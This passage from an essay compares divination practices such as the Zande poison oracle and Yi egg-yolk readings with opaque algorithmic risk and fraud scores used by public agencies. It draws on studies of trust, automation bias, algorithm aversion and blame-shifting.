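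It also makes the valid verdicts impartial. The sequence that confirms guilt and the one that confirms innocence each have probability d(1 − d), however strong the poison is. The mathematician John von Neumann recommended the same trick in 1951 for getting fair results from a biased coin. But the verdicts are still unrelated to whether the accused man committed adultery. If 20 of 100 accused men are guilty, a random oracle with even chances will give about 50 valid verdicts and find 25 men guilty. On average, only 5 of those 25 will have committed adultery.

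The double test detects only inconsistency, so a method that is wrong in the same way every time will pass. This limits its use for software, because an ordinary program with fixed settings always gives the same output for the same input. Running a claim through it twice would not show whether the first answer was right. A closer equivalent would be to change a detail that should not matter, such as the order in which a claimant lists two children, and see whether the score changes, though a model that passes this check may still be consistently wrong.

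A Zande could appeal to a higher authority, but *Spiders In and Out of Court*, a comparison of African oracles, points out that the final appeal was to the king's oracle, which used the same technique as the others.

If both oracles are random, the king's oracle will contradict half of the valid verdicts that reach it. The appeal ends the dispute without making the answer more likely to be right. An agency does the same if it handles a complaint by running the claim through the same model again.

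Other peoples had even weaker checks. The Mambila of Cameroon put yes-or-no questions to a spider. Contradictory answers would void a Zande verdict, but *Professor Garfinkel Visits the Soothsayers* describes how Mambila diviners treat them as a call to explore new possibilities. Among the Yi, a diviner reads bubbles around an egg yolk to choose which animal a sick client should sacrifice. A doubtful client can then ask a second diviner to burn a sheep's shoulder blade and read the cracks. Hong and Henrich report that if the cracks are unfavourable, the client repeats the whole procedure until a favourable sign appears. If each round had an even chance of success, about 94 per cent of clients would get a favourable sign within four rounds. A developer who tries twenty versions of a model on the same test cases and reports only the best score makes a similar mistake.

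### What people learn from one another

People consult a diviner only now and then, so few can judge a method from their own experience alone. Hong and Henrich built a computer simulation to find out what happens when people also learn from their neighbours. It represents each person's belief about how often a method works as a Beta(α, β) distribution, a curve over all possible success rates from 0 to 1. The number α stands for the evidence in favour and β for the evidence against, including whatever the person assumed at the start. The curve's average is α / (α + β). Suppose someone starts with Beta(1, 1), which treats every success rate as equally likely. After seeing three successes and one failure, they move to Beta(4, 2) and expect the method to work 67 per cent of the time.

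Evidence comes from personal experience, from other people's reports and from what other people do. A simulated person who sees neighbours using the method counts this in its favour. To decide whether to use it, the person draws a success rate p at random from the belief curve and goes ahead if

p × b > c

where b is the benefit of a correct answer and c is the cost of asking. If the benefit is five times the cost, any p above 0.2 is enough. A client can therefore expect a diviner to be wrong three times out of four and still have good reason to pay.

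Hong and Henrich set the true success rate at 10 per cent and ran the simulation over many generations. People's initial assumption about the method was represented by α. When its starting value was raised from 1 to 10 and then to 20, the average estimate of the success rate rose from 11 to 22 and then 34 per cent. Experience did not remove this effect, because each new generation started with the same assumption. Estimates also rose further above the true rate when people left 30 or 60 per cent of failures unreported.

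The effect of watching others was smaller and less regular. When the benefit was five times the cost, only 11 per cent of people used the method, and their neighbours took the low uptake as evidence against it. The average belief was 9 per cent, slightly below the truth. It rose to 14.5 per cent when the benefit was ten times the cost, and was 13.6 per cent at twenty times. At such high stakes nearly everyone uses the method, including people with serious doubts, so onlookers can no longer tell who believes in it.

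The simulated people never check whether the method does better than chance. Hong and Henrich think this is realistic, because many problems go away by themselves and people credit whatever they did just before. The result depends heavily on this assumption, though, and a simulation can only show that these mechanisms are sufficient to produce overconfidence.

Hong and Henrich asked 47 Yi adults what percentage of the time divination or magic works, using a Chinese word that also means "superstition". Most people had no trouble with percentages. The average answer was 64 per cent, and 83 per cent of people gave a figure above 50 per cent. Only 9 per cent said it never works. Answers did not vary with age, sex or schooling. Hong and Henrich suspect that people's real confidence is higher, since an outsider was asking. But most of the divination there concerns illness, and sick people often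 recover whatever they do, so "works" may partly mean that the patient got better.

Selective reporting can produce a figure like this without anybody lying. Take a method that is right half the time, and suppose people report every success but only half of the failures. Out of 100 uses, listeners hear of 50 successes and 25 failures, so the apparent success rate is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25) = 0.67, or 67 per cent.

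The closeness to the Yi average is a coincidence, because nobody knows how many failures go unreported among the Yi. Predictions of a baby's sex allow a better comparison, because guessing is right about half the time. Hong and a colleague collected such predictions from Chinese historical texts and found a reported success rate of around 90 per cent. If the methods were no better than guessing and writers recorded every success, they must have left out eight of every nine failures.

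Even an accurate count of a method's successes and failures may not help people who don't know how often guessing would succeed. Many Nuosu with little schooling told Hong that a diviner who got a baby's sex right half the time had mediocre to good ability.

### Why small doubts do not add up

The historian Keith Thomas argued that no failure could shake a believer in magic, because the believer could always explain it away. Hong thinks instead that each failure weakens belief a little, even when the believer accepts the excuse. He uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to show why.

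Let h be the claim that the oracle works, and a the claim that conditions were right on the day, with fresh poison and no broken taboo. A wrong verdict, d, means that h and a cannot both be true. Hong takes the new probability of h from the philosopher Michael Strevens:

P(h | d) = P(h) × [1 − P(a | h)] / [1 − P(a | h) × P(h)]

Suppose a man is 95 per cent sure that the oracle works, but thinks there is only a 50 per cent chance that conditions are suitable for it. After one wrong verdict, his confidence in the oracle falls to about 90 per cent, and he mostly blames the conditions. If he had been 90 per cent sure that the conditions were right, his confidence would have fallen to 66 per cent. A long list of taboos protects belief in the oracle because it makes it easy to believe that someone broke one of them.

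By the same arithmetic, excuses can't protect a method for ever. If the man who thought the conditions were as likely to be wrong as right saw five wrong verdicts in a row, his confidence would fall from 95 to 37 per cent. But an oracle that is right half the time by luck rarely gives that many wrong verdicts in a row, and its correct ones restore some of the lost confidence.

Some movements have collapsed after visible failures. Many Millerites, members of a religious movement in nineteenth-century America, left when the world didn't end on the date they expected. Everyday divination seldom fails so publicly. Hong admits that a small loss of belief is hard for an anthropologist to detect, so the field record fits Thomas's view roughly as well as Hong's. He proposes experiments that would measure people's confidence before and after a ritual fails.

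Hong gives several reasons why a population rarely gives up a useless method, even when individuals lose confidence in it. People forget failures or keep quiet about them, so their children hear mostly of successes. Without written records, nobody can add up the failures of different families. Doubters also keep taking part, because the ritual takes little effort or because they fear disapproval. Others mistake their conformity for belief, so a village can look unanimous to everyone in it even when most people have private doubts. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance.

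A people can lose an oracle and still keep the habit of consulting one. Markó reports in *Deaths by guns will never outnumber magic* that *benge* has since disappeared among the Azande, and that they have adopted a neighbouring people's oracle, *dabaya*. Its operator cuts a chicken's throat and reads the verdict from where the bird dies and how it lies. Azande still speak of *benge* with sorrow, which suggests that failure was not the reason they gave it up.

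### When a bad solution looks right

Some methods last because they seem like they should work. Saral, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions*, tested this with 480 people who played a game about feeding plants. Each player had nine plants and up to sixteen doses of nutrient. Blue doses cost 2 points, yellow 6 and red 10, but players didn't know these costs or the scoring rule. A plant added to the score if it received at least one dose of any colour, and extra doses added nothing. The best solution was therefore one blue dose for each plant. After six attempts, players wrote advice for the next group, who could see their predecessors' final scores and choose which predecessor to learn from. Each chain of players ran for four generations.

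Half of the players saw only grey plants, and their scores improved by about 17 points per generation. The other half saw coloured plants, and their scores showed no clear improvement. Many of them matched the colours, giving red nutrient to red plants and a mixture of red and blue to purple ones, which cost about five times as much as the best solution. Players who saw coloured plants also experimented less, trying an average of 4.6 different solutions in six attempts, compared with 5.4 in the grey version.

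Players with coloured plants paid attention to results, choosing the highest-scoring predecessor 78 per cent of the time, but this helped little when the predecessors had all tried similar things. Luck also hid the waste, because matching the colours used about 72 more points than the best solution, while chance alone could move the score of a fully fed field by up to 360.

Colour matching was wasteful, but it still fed every plant and earned about nine-tenths of the best average score. The experiment is therefore better evidence about wasteful methods than about methods that don't work at all. It also doesn't show how much a method's appeal matters outside the laboratory. Hong and Henrich think tradition can override intuition, and cite Margaret Mead's finding that among the Manus of Papua New Guinea, adults were more prone to magical thinking than children.

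### What a public agency shares with the diviner's clients

An agency, like a diviner's client, can be misled by taking its neighbours' use of a method as evidence that it works. If a council buys a fraud model because ten other councils use it, and they bought it for the same reason, the eleven purchases are very little evidence that the model works. Caseworkers who privately distrust a score may keep following it because their colleagues seem content with it. New staff start with the training manual and the supplier's claims, much as each generation in the simulation started with the old assumption.

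An agency can also save money by using a weak model. If checking a flagged claim costs £50 and catching a fraud saves £1,000, the agency gains whenever more than one flag in twenty is correct. Managers can reasonably keep using a model whose flags are wrong nine times out of ten, provided that they know its error rate and count the harm to the people it wrongly flags. An outsider who sees only that they keep using it can't tell whether they believe it is accurate.

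Keeping records should remove the mechanisms that depend on forgetting. A computer can log every score, decision and successful appeal, so an agency needn't rely on the cases people remember. An auditor can add up failures from offices that have no contact with each other, and can compare the model with random selection, as DWP does, to see what chance would have achieved. If the agency writes down in advance which errors it will blame on bad data, it can't invent the category afterwards. Anonymous surveys of caseworkers would reveal doubts they keep private.

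These safeguards work only if somebody uses them. A log doesn't help if managers publish the successes and leave the failures in a database, and some agencies have explained away failures for years while holding the relevant figures in their own files. A log also can't include outcomes that nobody observes.

Keeping records also does little to make a bad idea less appealing. An agency may never try a simpler method because a complex model looks like the right tool for a complex problem, and its records will then contain nothing to compare the model with. To compare the two, the agency would have to try a simpler method, such as a short checklist, on some of the same claims and count the errors from both.

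## Experiments on trust in opaque predictions

A record of a method's errors does little good unless seeing it makes people trust the method less. Experiments on how people respond to predictions they can't inspect have had mixed results. In some, people believed predictions that the researchers had made up, while in others they ignored software that predicted better than they did.

### Predictions with nothing behind them

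Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *Super-Intelligence or Superstition*, compared belief in AI with belief in astrology among 238 online participants. Each person gave a date, time and place of birth, took a short personality test, and played an investment game with $10,000 of pretend money. They then read three predictions about how they would invest in future, one supposedly from an AI model, one from their star sign and one from their personality type. The researchers had prepared every prediction in advance and ignored the participants' answers. Half of the participants read that they were rational investors who would earn above-average returns, and the rest that they were impulsive and would do badly.

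Participants rated each prediction from 1 to 7 for validity, reliability, usefulness and how well it fitted them. People who believed the astrological prediction also tended to believe the AI one. After the researchers controlled for age, education, attitudes to AI and other traits, each extra point for astrology was associated with 0.31 extra points for AI, and each extra point for the personality test with 0.46.

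Paranormal belief also predicted belief in the AI prediction. The researchers measured paranormal belief with 15 statements, such as "Black cats can bring bad luck". Someone who scored 20 points higher on this scale, a typical difference, would rate the AI prediction about 0.4 points more valid. A typical difference in enthusiasm for AI had nearly the same effect. But the scale measures religion as well as superstition. Four of the 15 statements concern God, the devil, heaven and hell, and the survival of the soul, so a devout person would get a raised score even if they didn't believe in horoscopes.

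Lee and colleagues expected analytic thinkers to find AI more credible than astrology. They measured analytic thinking with trick questions (if you overtake the runner in second place, what place are you in?) and a questionnaire about enjoying hard problems. Analytic thinking made no significant difference. Each extra point was associated with a rise of 0.13 in the AI prediction's perceived validity (95 per cent confidence interval −0.01 to 0.26). The true effect could be zero, but the interval almost rules out analytic thinkers having been more sceptical about validity.

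The experiment can't show that people believe AI for the same bad reasons that they believe horoscopes, because the three predictions were almost identical after their opening sentences. Each told participants who received flattering predictions that they relied on reason and not emotion when investing. A woman who thinks of herself as a rational investor would agree with all three, whatever she thinks of astrology. Some people also give high ratings to everything. Either habit would produce the correlation without any superstition. The researchers could have reduced the first problem by randomly assigning different content to each source.

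Participants' ratings of a prediction's validity depended more on whether it was flattering than on its source. Among women with a bachelor's degree, the baseline group, flattering AI predictions scored about 5.1 out of 7 for validity. Flattering astrological predictions scored 0.66 points lower. Unflattering AI predictions scored 1.19 points lower, at about 3.9, just below the neutral midpoint of 4. Lee (2024), in *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction*, a thesis on the same participants, treats this as a "personal validation effect". A fraud flag is never flattering, so people who are flagged may well be harder to convince than the average participant.

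The participants also had some reason other than superstition to believe what they read, since the university researchers running the experiment had told them that the predictions drew on their answers.

In *Dice in the Black Box*, Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2018) asked twelve people to write about three recent events that had affected them emotionally, while a gauge on the screen appeared to measure how positive or negative their writing was. The gauge actually moved at random with each longer word, and over time it drifted up or down. Participants gave its accuracy a median rating of 5 on a scale from 1 to 7, or "slightly accurate".

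Several people who tested the gauge were satisfied with it, although its readings were random. One typed "father" and "trust", saw the gauge rise both times, and decided that it understood family and trust to be good things. Another explained a poor reading by saying "I did not give it enough to work with". Three wrote as if the program could detect how they really felt, whatever their words said. Excuses like these protect people's belief in an oracle, and these users made them within a single session.

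Springer and colleagues call this a small pilot and don't claim that its 12 participants represent anyone else. Four of them came through the researchers' own contacts, and the researchers adjusted the system after each of those four. Nobody used a gauge that worked, so there is no way to tell whether people would have rated a real one higher. Luck also helped the gauge seem accurate. A gauge that drifts up or down at random will agree with a clearly happy or clearly sad writer about half the time, and those writers would have had some reason to call it accurate.

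In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), a survey about programs that write text or make images, 89 per cent of respondents reported limited trust in the output, distrust, or uncertainty. People who didn't use such programs trusted them least. But these general opinions are not enough to predict what someone will do with a particular answer, because a person who distrusts chatbots may still be too busy to check it.

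Superstition in the narrow sense requires people to keep trusting a method after it fails, and neither experiment lasted long enough to test this. The experiments show that people will put some trust in a meaningless prediction when they first see it, especially if it is pleasant, which is a much weaker finding.

### Risk scores with and without explanations

Officials usually read predictions about other people and have a file to compare them with. Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, imitated this situation with online workers in the United States. The workers did not have to be judges or loan officers, so the results are better evidence of how people in general handle risk scores than of how trained officials do.

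The researchers built one model to predict whether defendants would miss their trial or be arrested again if released, and another to predict whether borrowers would fail to repay. They then asked 1,156 people to judge defendants and 732 to judge borrowers. Each person read 40 short profiles and estimated the risk for each on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent, in steps of ten. Better estimates earned a larger bonus, according to this formula:

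score = 1 − (p − o)²

Here p is the estimate, written as a number from 0 to 1, and o is the outcome, which is 1 if the bad event happened and 0 if it didn't. An estimate of 30 per cent scores 0.91 if the defendant causes no trouble and 0.51 if he does.

| Who or what made the estimate | Defendants | Borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| People who saw no risk score | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| People who saw the risk score | 0.774 | 0.802 |
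| People who guessed first, then saw the score and could revise | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| People who saw the score and then learned each outcome | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| The model alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |
| The answer "30 per cent" every time | 0.781 | 0.806 |

The last row is calculated from the rate of bad outcomes, which was 32.3 per cent among the sampled defendants and 26 per cent among the sampled loans. People who saw the risk score did better than people who didn't, but on average they still did slightly worse than someone who ignored every profile and always answered 30 per cent. The model did only about 0.02 better than that fixed answer.

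Another group saw the risk score with an explanation that listed the facts that had raised or lowered the risk. Their estimates were no better than those of people who saw the score alone. Explanations also did not reliably help people follow the model when it was right and resist it when it was wrong. People who judged borrowers became a little better at this, while those who judged defendants relied on the model less when its predictions were better. Explanations may still be useful in other ways, such as helping someone appeal.

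Green and Chen also asked participants how accurate they thought the model was. No group's answers rose with the accuracy of the predictions its members had seen, and some groups' answers fell as accuracy rose. This seems to support the critics' claim that trust doesn't depend on results, but participants had little chance to judge the model's accuracy. Everyone saw the same model, and its accuracy varied between participants only because they had drawn different profiles. Most participants, like many officials, never learned what the defendants and borrowers had gone on to do, so they had no results to go by.

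Learning the outcomes made things worse, however. For the first defendant, 42.9 per cent of this group gave the same estimate as the model. Over the next 39 defendants, the figure averaged 26.4 per cent, and people made more extreme predictions, such as 0 or 100 per cent. Green and Chen's explanation is that each outcome was a yes or no, so people began to predict a yes or no themselves. A prediction of 40 per cent looks wrong to someone who thinks this way, whatever happens. Caseworkers who learn the results of individual cases could make the same mistake, and error rates over many cases would be more useful to them.

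### Following advice that fits a prejudice

Participants didn't follow the risk score equally for everyone. Green and Chen measured its influence as

influence = (p − b) / (r − b)

where p is a participant's estimate, b is the average estimate by people who saw no score, and r is the model's prediction. An influence of 0 means that the participant ignored the model, and 1 means that the participant adopted its figure. When the model gave a higher risk than unaided people did, its influence was 0.50 for black defendants and 0.12 for white ones. Suppose that unaided people put the risk at 30 per cent and the model put it at 50 per cent. On average, participants would then raise their estimate to 40 per cent for a black defendant but only to about 32 per cent for a white one. Asking people to make their own estimate first shrank the gap from 0.38 to 0.07.

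Political scientists use the term selective adherence for following advice when it matches a stereotype and discounting it when it doesn't. In *Public Administration Meets Artificial Intelligence*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc argue that research on algorithms in government needs to take such biases seriously. They also tested for selective adherence and automation bias in the Netherlands. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

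In their first experiment, participants received a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about that teacher. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. The first group did not follow the prediction more often than the second, which is evidence against the idea that people defer to machines in particular. In a second experiment, the researchers varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Again, it made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person.

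A third experiment, with 1,345 Dutch civil servants, found no automation bias either, and no selective adherence. It took place soon after a national scandal over wrongful fraud accusations against parents who claimed childcare benefits. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but nobody had tested the same civil servants before the scandal.

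These experiments count against the idea that people treat software as a higher authority. The participants used advice from a machine much as they used advice from a person, and in the second experiment they followed it most readily when it suited a prejudice. They were more like the Yi clients who repeated a reading until they got a favourable sign than like a ruler who obeys an oracle. But the teachers were imaginary, and a wrong answer had no consequences for the participants.

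### What officials do at work

Automation bias can lead a caseworker to act on a wrong alert, or to overlook a problem because the computer raised no alert. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), earlier studies found that people rely too heavily on software when tasks are complicated and time is short, and less so when they expect to answer to others for the result. Many benefits offices have all three conditions, so it is hard to predict from these studies whether their staff will rely too heavily on it.

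The same work examined a telephone hotline for reports of child abuse, where staff used a risk score to decide which reports to investigate. For a time the computer displayed some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow these than correct ones, even though overriding the recommendation required a supervisor's approval. They also had the caller's account and other records, which evidently gave them enough information to doubt some of the wrong scores. This is good evidence against the superstition comparison because it comes from real decisions and real errors. But the result depends on staff having independent information, and an employee who saw only a name and a score would have nothing to check the score against.

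Judges have often been more inclined to ignore software than to obey it. Green and Chen describe how Kentucky and Virginia introduced risk scores partly to reduce the number of people jailed before trial. Judges frequently overrode recommendations to release a defendant, and they relied on the scores less over time. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes the first field experiment of its kind, in which a judge received risk scores in randomly selected cases. The scores had little overall effect on the judge's decisions.

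This independence can do harm. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) cites a finding that 90 per cent of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it, so they would have predicted better by always following its advice. A person who always follows a machine therefore isn't necessarily being credulous. These judges may still have decided well, since a judge can have reasons for a decision that have nothing to do with prediction.

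Some people ignore good advice because of how following it would look. A worker may seem lazy for always accepting the computer's recommendation or old-fashioned for never accepting it. In the same work's online experiment, people classified images with help from an AI, and concern about how they would look to others led them to disregard useful advice. An official's willingness to follow a score may therefore reflect social pressure in the office more than the official's own beliefs.

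The most encouraging result comes from *Better Together* (2025), a field experiment in child protection. Hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21 per cent when social workers had support from an algorithm. Decisions were also better than either the workers or the algorithm would have made alone, probably because the algorithm helped workers pick out new information about families, and the workers had information that the algorithm lacked. Green and Chen's participants, by contrast, could add almost nothing, since the profiles they saw contained little that the model hadn't already used.

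### Losing trust after a visible mistake

In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey used the term "algorithm aversion" for people's tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it makes fewer than they do. In one of their experiments, people forecast how well business students would do, then chose whether their pay would depend on their own forecasts or a statistical model's. People who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, although it had done better than they had. Green and Chen, summarizing later research, also report that people forgive errors by other people more easily than errors by algorithms.

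Dietvorst's participants gave up a good method after seeing it fail occasionally. This is nearly the opposite of what critics say about oracles, since the Azande explained away the poison oracle's wrong verdicts and kept consulting it. If everyone reacted as Dietvorst's participants did, the critics' premise that officials keep trusting a failing system would be false.

A narrower form of the premise could still hold, because people develop algorithm aversion only when they see an algorithm's mistakes. Someone who forecasts students' grades learns how the students did, but many of a fraud model's errors are never discovered. Opacity can hide errors as well as reasoning, so officials may trust a bad system because they have never seen its mistakes.

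People in a laboratory can also stop using the algorithm whenever they like, whereas a caseworker may have to follow it regardless of her opinion. According to *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* (2025), Spanish inspectors who used an early-warning tool called SALER had difficulty interpreting its logic, and caseworkers elsewhere reported that predictive scores encouraged them to focus on easier clients. Neither group seems to have revered the tools. An agency can depend on a system that its staff distrust, and experiments on individual belief can't detect this dependence.

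### Officials and language models

Public bodies now also use language models, programs that write text in reply to a request. These are at least as opaque as a fraud model. But a judge can check a language model's draft against the law, whereas a reader has nothing to check in a number given without an explanation.

In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) tested an assistant called JudgeGPT with 1,559 judges from 118 courts in Pakistan. They randomly assigned the judges to receive the assistant with training in how to use it, the assistant with general training on technology and law, or only the general training. Judges with the specific training were more likely to adopt the assistant. The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* reports that most of the productivity gains disappeared without that training.

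Judges mostly made the decisions themselves. In about a fifth of their requests, they asked JudgeGPT to evaluate a decision or draft the reasoning on its own, and training made them more likely to decide first and use the program only to write up the decision. A fifth is still a considerable share if the people in those cases expected a judge to do the thinking. It's also not clear from the requests how carefully judges checked the program's answers.

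In Los Angeles, researchers tested a chatbot with nonprofit caseworkers who help people claim benefits. The caseworkers answered difficult multiple-choice questions of the kind clients ask. Those without the chatbot got 49 per cent right. The others saw chatbot suggestions, whose accuracy the researchers varied from 53 to 100 per cent. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports an average improvement in accuracy of 40 per cent, with the largest gains on the hardest cases.

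Even the worst version of the chatbot was right slightly more often than the unaided caseworkers. A caseworker who copied every suggestion without thinking would therefore have done better, on average, than one who worked alone, even though the copying might have looked like blind faith. But the chatbot's wrong answers would still have harmed the clients who received them. In a 14-week pilot, caseworkers tended to use the chatbot less as time passed.

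Civil servants often say they check a model's output. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) surveyed 175 people who had taken part in a trial of a language model. Participants described comparing its answers with their own reading of the document, and some weren't sure whether to trust it. People tend to describe their own habits generously, so this is weaker evidence than the hotline study, which compared what staff did when scores were right and when they were wrong.

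### Skinner's pigeons and the people who are scored

People other than officials might also become superstitious about software. The legal scholar John Danaher argued in 2019 that AI will bring a new era of "techno-superstition" among the people who live and work under it. He thinks we are increasingly inside the black box, receiving scores and signals without knowing what produces them, rather than outside it trying to look in at the AI, as we usually imagine.

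Danaher compares people in this position to pigeons in an experiment that the American psychologist B. F. Skinner published in 1948. Skinner put hungry pigeons in cages and fed them at regular intervals, whatever they did. Six of the eight birds developed odd habits. One turned anticlockwise in circles, and another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage. Skinner reasoned that each bird did more of whatever it happened to be doing when food arrived, which made it likely to be doing the same thing when food next arrived. He compared the birds to a bowler who twists his arm after the ball has left his hand.

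Danaher argues, roughly, that people who depend on scores whose workings they can't see, such as credit scores, develop rituals that give them an illusion of control. In this account, people try things that might raise the score. If it rises, they credit whatever they did last, although it may have had no effect. Websites encourage this by offering advice on how to improve a credit score, some of it dubious.

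Danaher suspects that explanations will strengthen the illusion of control. If a lender tells someone which factors counted against her, she may feel that she understands the system and can influence it, even though the explanation is too simple to help. He cites Green and Chen's experiment, in which extra information did little to improve people's judgments and sometimes made them worse. But the participants were judging other people, so they had no score of their own to raise, and nobody asked them whether they felt in control. The experiment shows that explanations can fail to improve a decision, but not how they affect the person the decision is about.

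Later work on pigeons has also weakened the analogy. In 1971 John Staddon and Virginia Simmelhag repeated Skinner's experiment and recorded the birds' behaviour throughout each interval between feedings. The birds ended up behaving much alike, moving about in various ways early in the interval and mostly pecking as the food became due. If the habits had come from lucky coincidences, each bird should have had its own. William Timberlake and Gary Lucas concluded in 1985 that the habits in such experiments were largely normal feeding behaviour. On this account the birds were expecting food, and nothing suggests they thought they were causing it.

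Experiments on people provide better evidence for an illusion of control. In 1975 the psychologist Ellen Langer reported an experiment in which office workers bought one-dollar lottery tickets. Some chose their ticket and others were given one. Langer later had someone offer to buy the tickets back. Those who had chosen asked for $8.67 on average, and the others asked for $1.96, although choosing a ticket didn't improve its chances of winning. In 1987 Koichi Ono tried a version of Skinner's experiment on 20 Japanese students, who received points at times unrelated to their actions. Some developed persistent routines with the levers in front of them, and one began jumping and touching the ceiling. Others developed no lasting ritual. Danaher's conclusion therefore doesn't depend on the pigeons, but people vary much more than his comparison suggests.

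### Folk theories that turn out to be right

Skinner's pigeons could do nothing to bring the food sooner. A scoring system is different because the score usually depends on something the person has done, so a habit that looks like a ritual, such as charging a phone before applying for a loan, may actually help.

Researchers call people's informal ideas about how an opaque algorithm works "folk theories". Motahhare Eslami and colleagues interviewed 40 Facebook users about the program that chooses which of their friends' posts they see. They reported in 2015 that more than half hadn't known the program existed, and that some had assumed friends whose posts didn't appear were avoiding them. In a second paper, the researchers listed ten folk theories and reported that users made plans based on them. One theory, which was broadly correct, was that Facebook shows more from friends whose posts a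 user often likes or comments on.

Beliefs about credit scores are similarly mixed. Many Americans correctly think that paying bills on time raises their score. The company behind the widely used FICO score says that payment history makes up about 35 per cent of it. Many also wrongly think that checking their own score lowers it. Someone who pays on time and avoids checking her score because of these beliefs is acting on one true theory and one superstition. She can't tell which is which from experience alone, because her score changes for many reasons at once.

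Hatim Rahman, who studies work under algorithms, followed freelancers on an online platform after it replaced a simple rating with a score that nobody could work out. Some freelancers experimented with different tactics to raise the score. Others protected themselves by limiting what they did on the platform. This second group knew they didn't understand the score and tried to reduce its effect on them, so their response involved no illusion of control.

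A strange ritual can even affect the result if the system is bad enough. In 2021 journalists at the Bavarian public broadcaster tested software that judged job applicants' personalities from short videos. The same actress got different results when she put on glasses or had a bookshelf in the background. An applicant who arranged some books behind her chair before an interview would look superstitious, but she would be right that the background mattered, which an employer who trusted the software would have missed.

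These cases also suggest a way to test whether an explanation is useful or encourages an illusion. If a lender tells a borrower that a high card balance lowered her score, she can pay it off and see whether the score goes up. An auditor could test this more reliably by changing only the balance in many files and rerunning the model. An explanation that passes gives the borrower some real control, while one that fails is no better than a diviner's advice, even if it sounds clear.

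Danaher recommends that people stop performing rituals to influence algorithms and leave the system, so that machines do what they do best while people do something else. This advice is for workers, and a person who needs a benefit to pay her rent can't follow it. His comparison with superstition also fits her less well than it fits Facebook users, freelancers and borrowers, who receive a stream of posts, ratings or scores and can try something and watch what happens. A claimant flagged by a fraud model may never see her score or even know it exists. She gets a delay or a refusal, perhaps only once, so she has very little to base a ritual on.

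## How an impersonal procedure shifts responsibility

An official can find a score useful without believing it. If an investigation goes badly and the claimant complains to a newspaper, the official can reply that the system selected the case. Diviners have long protected rulers and families from blame in the same way, whether or not their predictions came true. Experiments in which officials deferred no more to software than to people don't count against this explanation, because an official can use a score to deflect blame even if she doubts it.

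### Why people trust a verdict with no author

People who hear a claim usually consider who is making it and what that person stands to gain. Mercier (2020), in *The Cultural Evolution of Oaths, Ordeals, and Lie Detectors*, calls this habit "epistemic vigilance". Suppose a child falls ill in a village where people blame illness on witchcraft, and her uncle accuses a neighbour with whom he is disputing a field. Anyone who knows about the dispute will discount the accusation.

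According to Boyer (2020), in *Why divination?*, a diviner gets round this suspicion by showing that the answer is not the diviner's own. This ostensive detachment works in four steps:

1. The diviner uses a procedure that nobody present seems to control, such as throwing dice or shuffling cards.
2. The clients don't treat the result as anyone's statement.
3. If nobody made the statement, nobody's interests can have shaped it.
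4. The clients give it more weight than they would give to the uncle.

The same reasoning could explain why people in many societies travel a long way to consult a diviner who doesn't know them. Boyer points out that they have less reason to suspect a distant diviner of bias, though no reason to expect better answers.

The reasoning goes wrong at the last step. As with the Zande poison oracle, a random verdict is no more likely to fall on a guilty person than on an innocent one. Rolling dice prevents a grudge from deciding the verdict, but it adds nothing to what the uncle already knows about who is guilty.

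Boyer thinks detachment matters most when a verdict will help some people and hurt others. If the uncle's relatives take his side and the neighbour's relatives take hers, the village may split. An oracle's verdict gives everyone a focal point, meaning an answer that people settle on because each expects the others to. Nearly everyone can accept it easily, since only the person blamed loses much by it. Mercier and Boyer (2021), in *Truth-making institutions*, extend the argument to oaths, ordeals and trial by jury, all of which establish an official version of events. They add that individuals use such institutions to win support for the version that suits them.

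An impersonal procedure still needs people to believe in it, though, since a village that thought the dice were random would have no reason to punish anyone because of how they landed. And if the diviner contributes nothing to the answer, it is odd that Yi and Wa villagers care so much which diviner they consult.

### Hunting by burnt bone

In 1957 the American social scientist Omar Khayyam Moore suggested that a method could improve a decision even if it predicted nothing. His example was the Naskapi and Montagnais hunters of northeastern Canada. Barrett and Doughty (1999) retell his account in *Magic, Innovation and Decision Making*. When caribou were scarce, hunters heated the shoulder blade of an animal they had already eaten until the bone cracked. They held it in a fixed position and read the cracks and burnt spots as a map of where to hunt.

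Moore proposed that the bone spread the hunting at random. Suppose there are two valleys, and caribou learn to avoid whichever one the hunters visit more. If hunters go east 70 per cent of the time because they did well there last year, the herd will soon move west, and they will succeed on only 30 per cent of trips. Hunters who choose by tossing a coin will succeed on half of their trips, whatever the caribou do. Machinamenta's *Randomization as an advantage in divination* (2019) quotes the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who took up the idea in *The Secret of Our Success*, and compares the idea to any game in which an opponent tries to guess one's next move.

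This is a clever hypothesis with little evidence behind it. Moore relied on another anthropologist's descriptions and had no records comparing hunters who used the bones with hunters who didn't. The cracks may not have been very random either, since people held the bone over the fire and read the result.

Moore also noticed that a hunter who follows the bone has not made "a purely personal choice". If the valley is empty, nobody has to answer to hungry families for a bad guess. This second benefit would remain even if the caribou learned nothing and the randomness was useless.

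A benefits agency also has opponents who adapt, so Moore's argument supports checking some claims at random, because fraudsters can't learn to predict random checks. It doesn't support using a fraud score, which relies on patterns that fraudsters could avoid if they discovered them. Agencies keep the scores secret partly for that reason. Like the shoulder blade, though, a fraud score protects the person who decides from blame.

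### Why officials in a weak position turn to numbers

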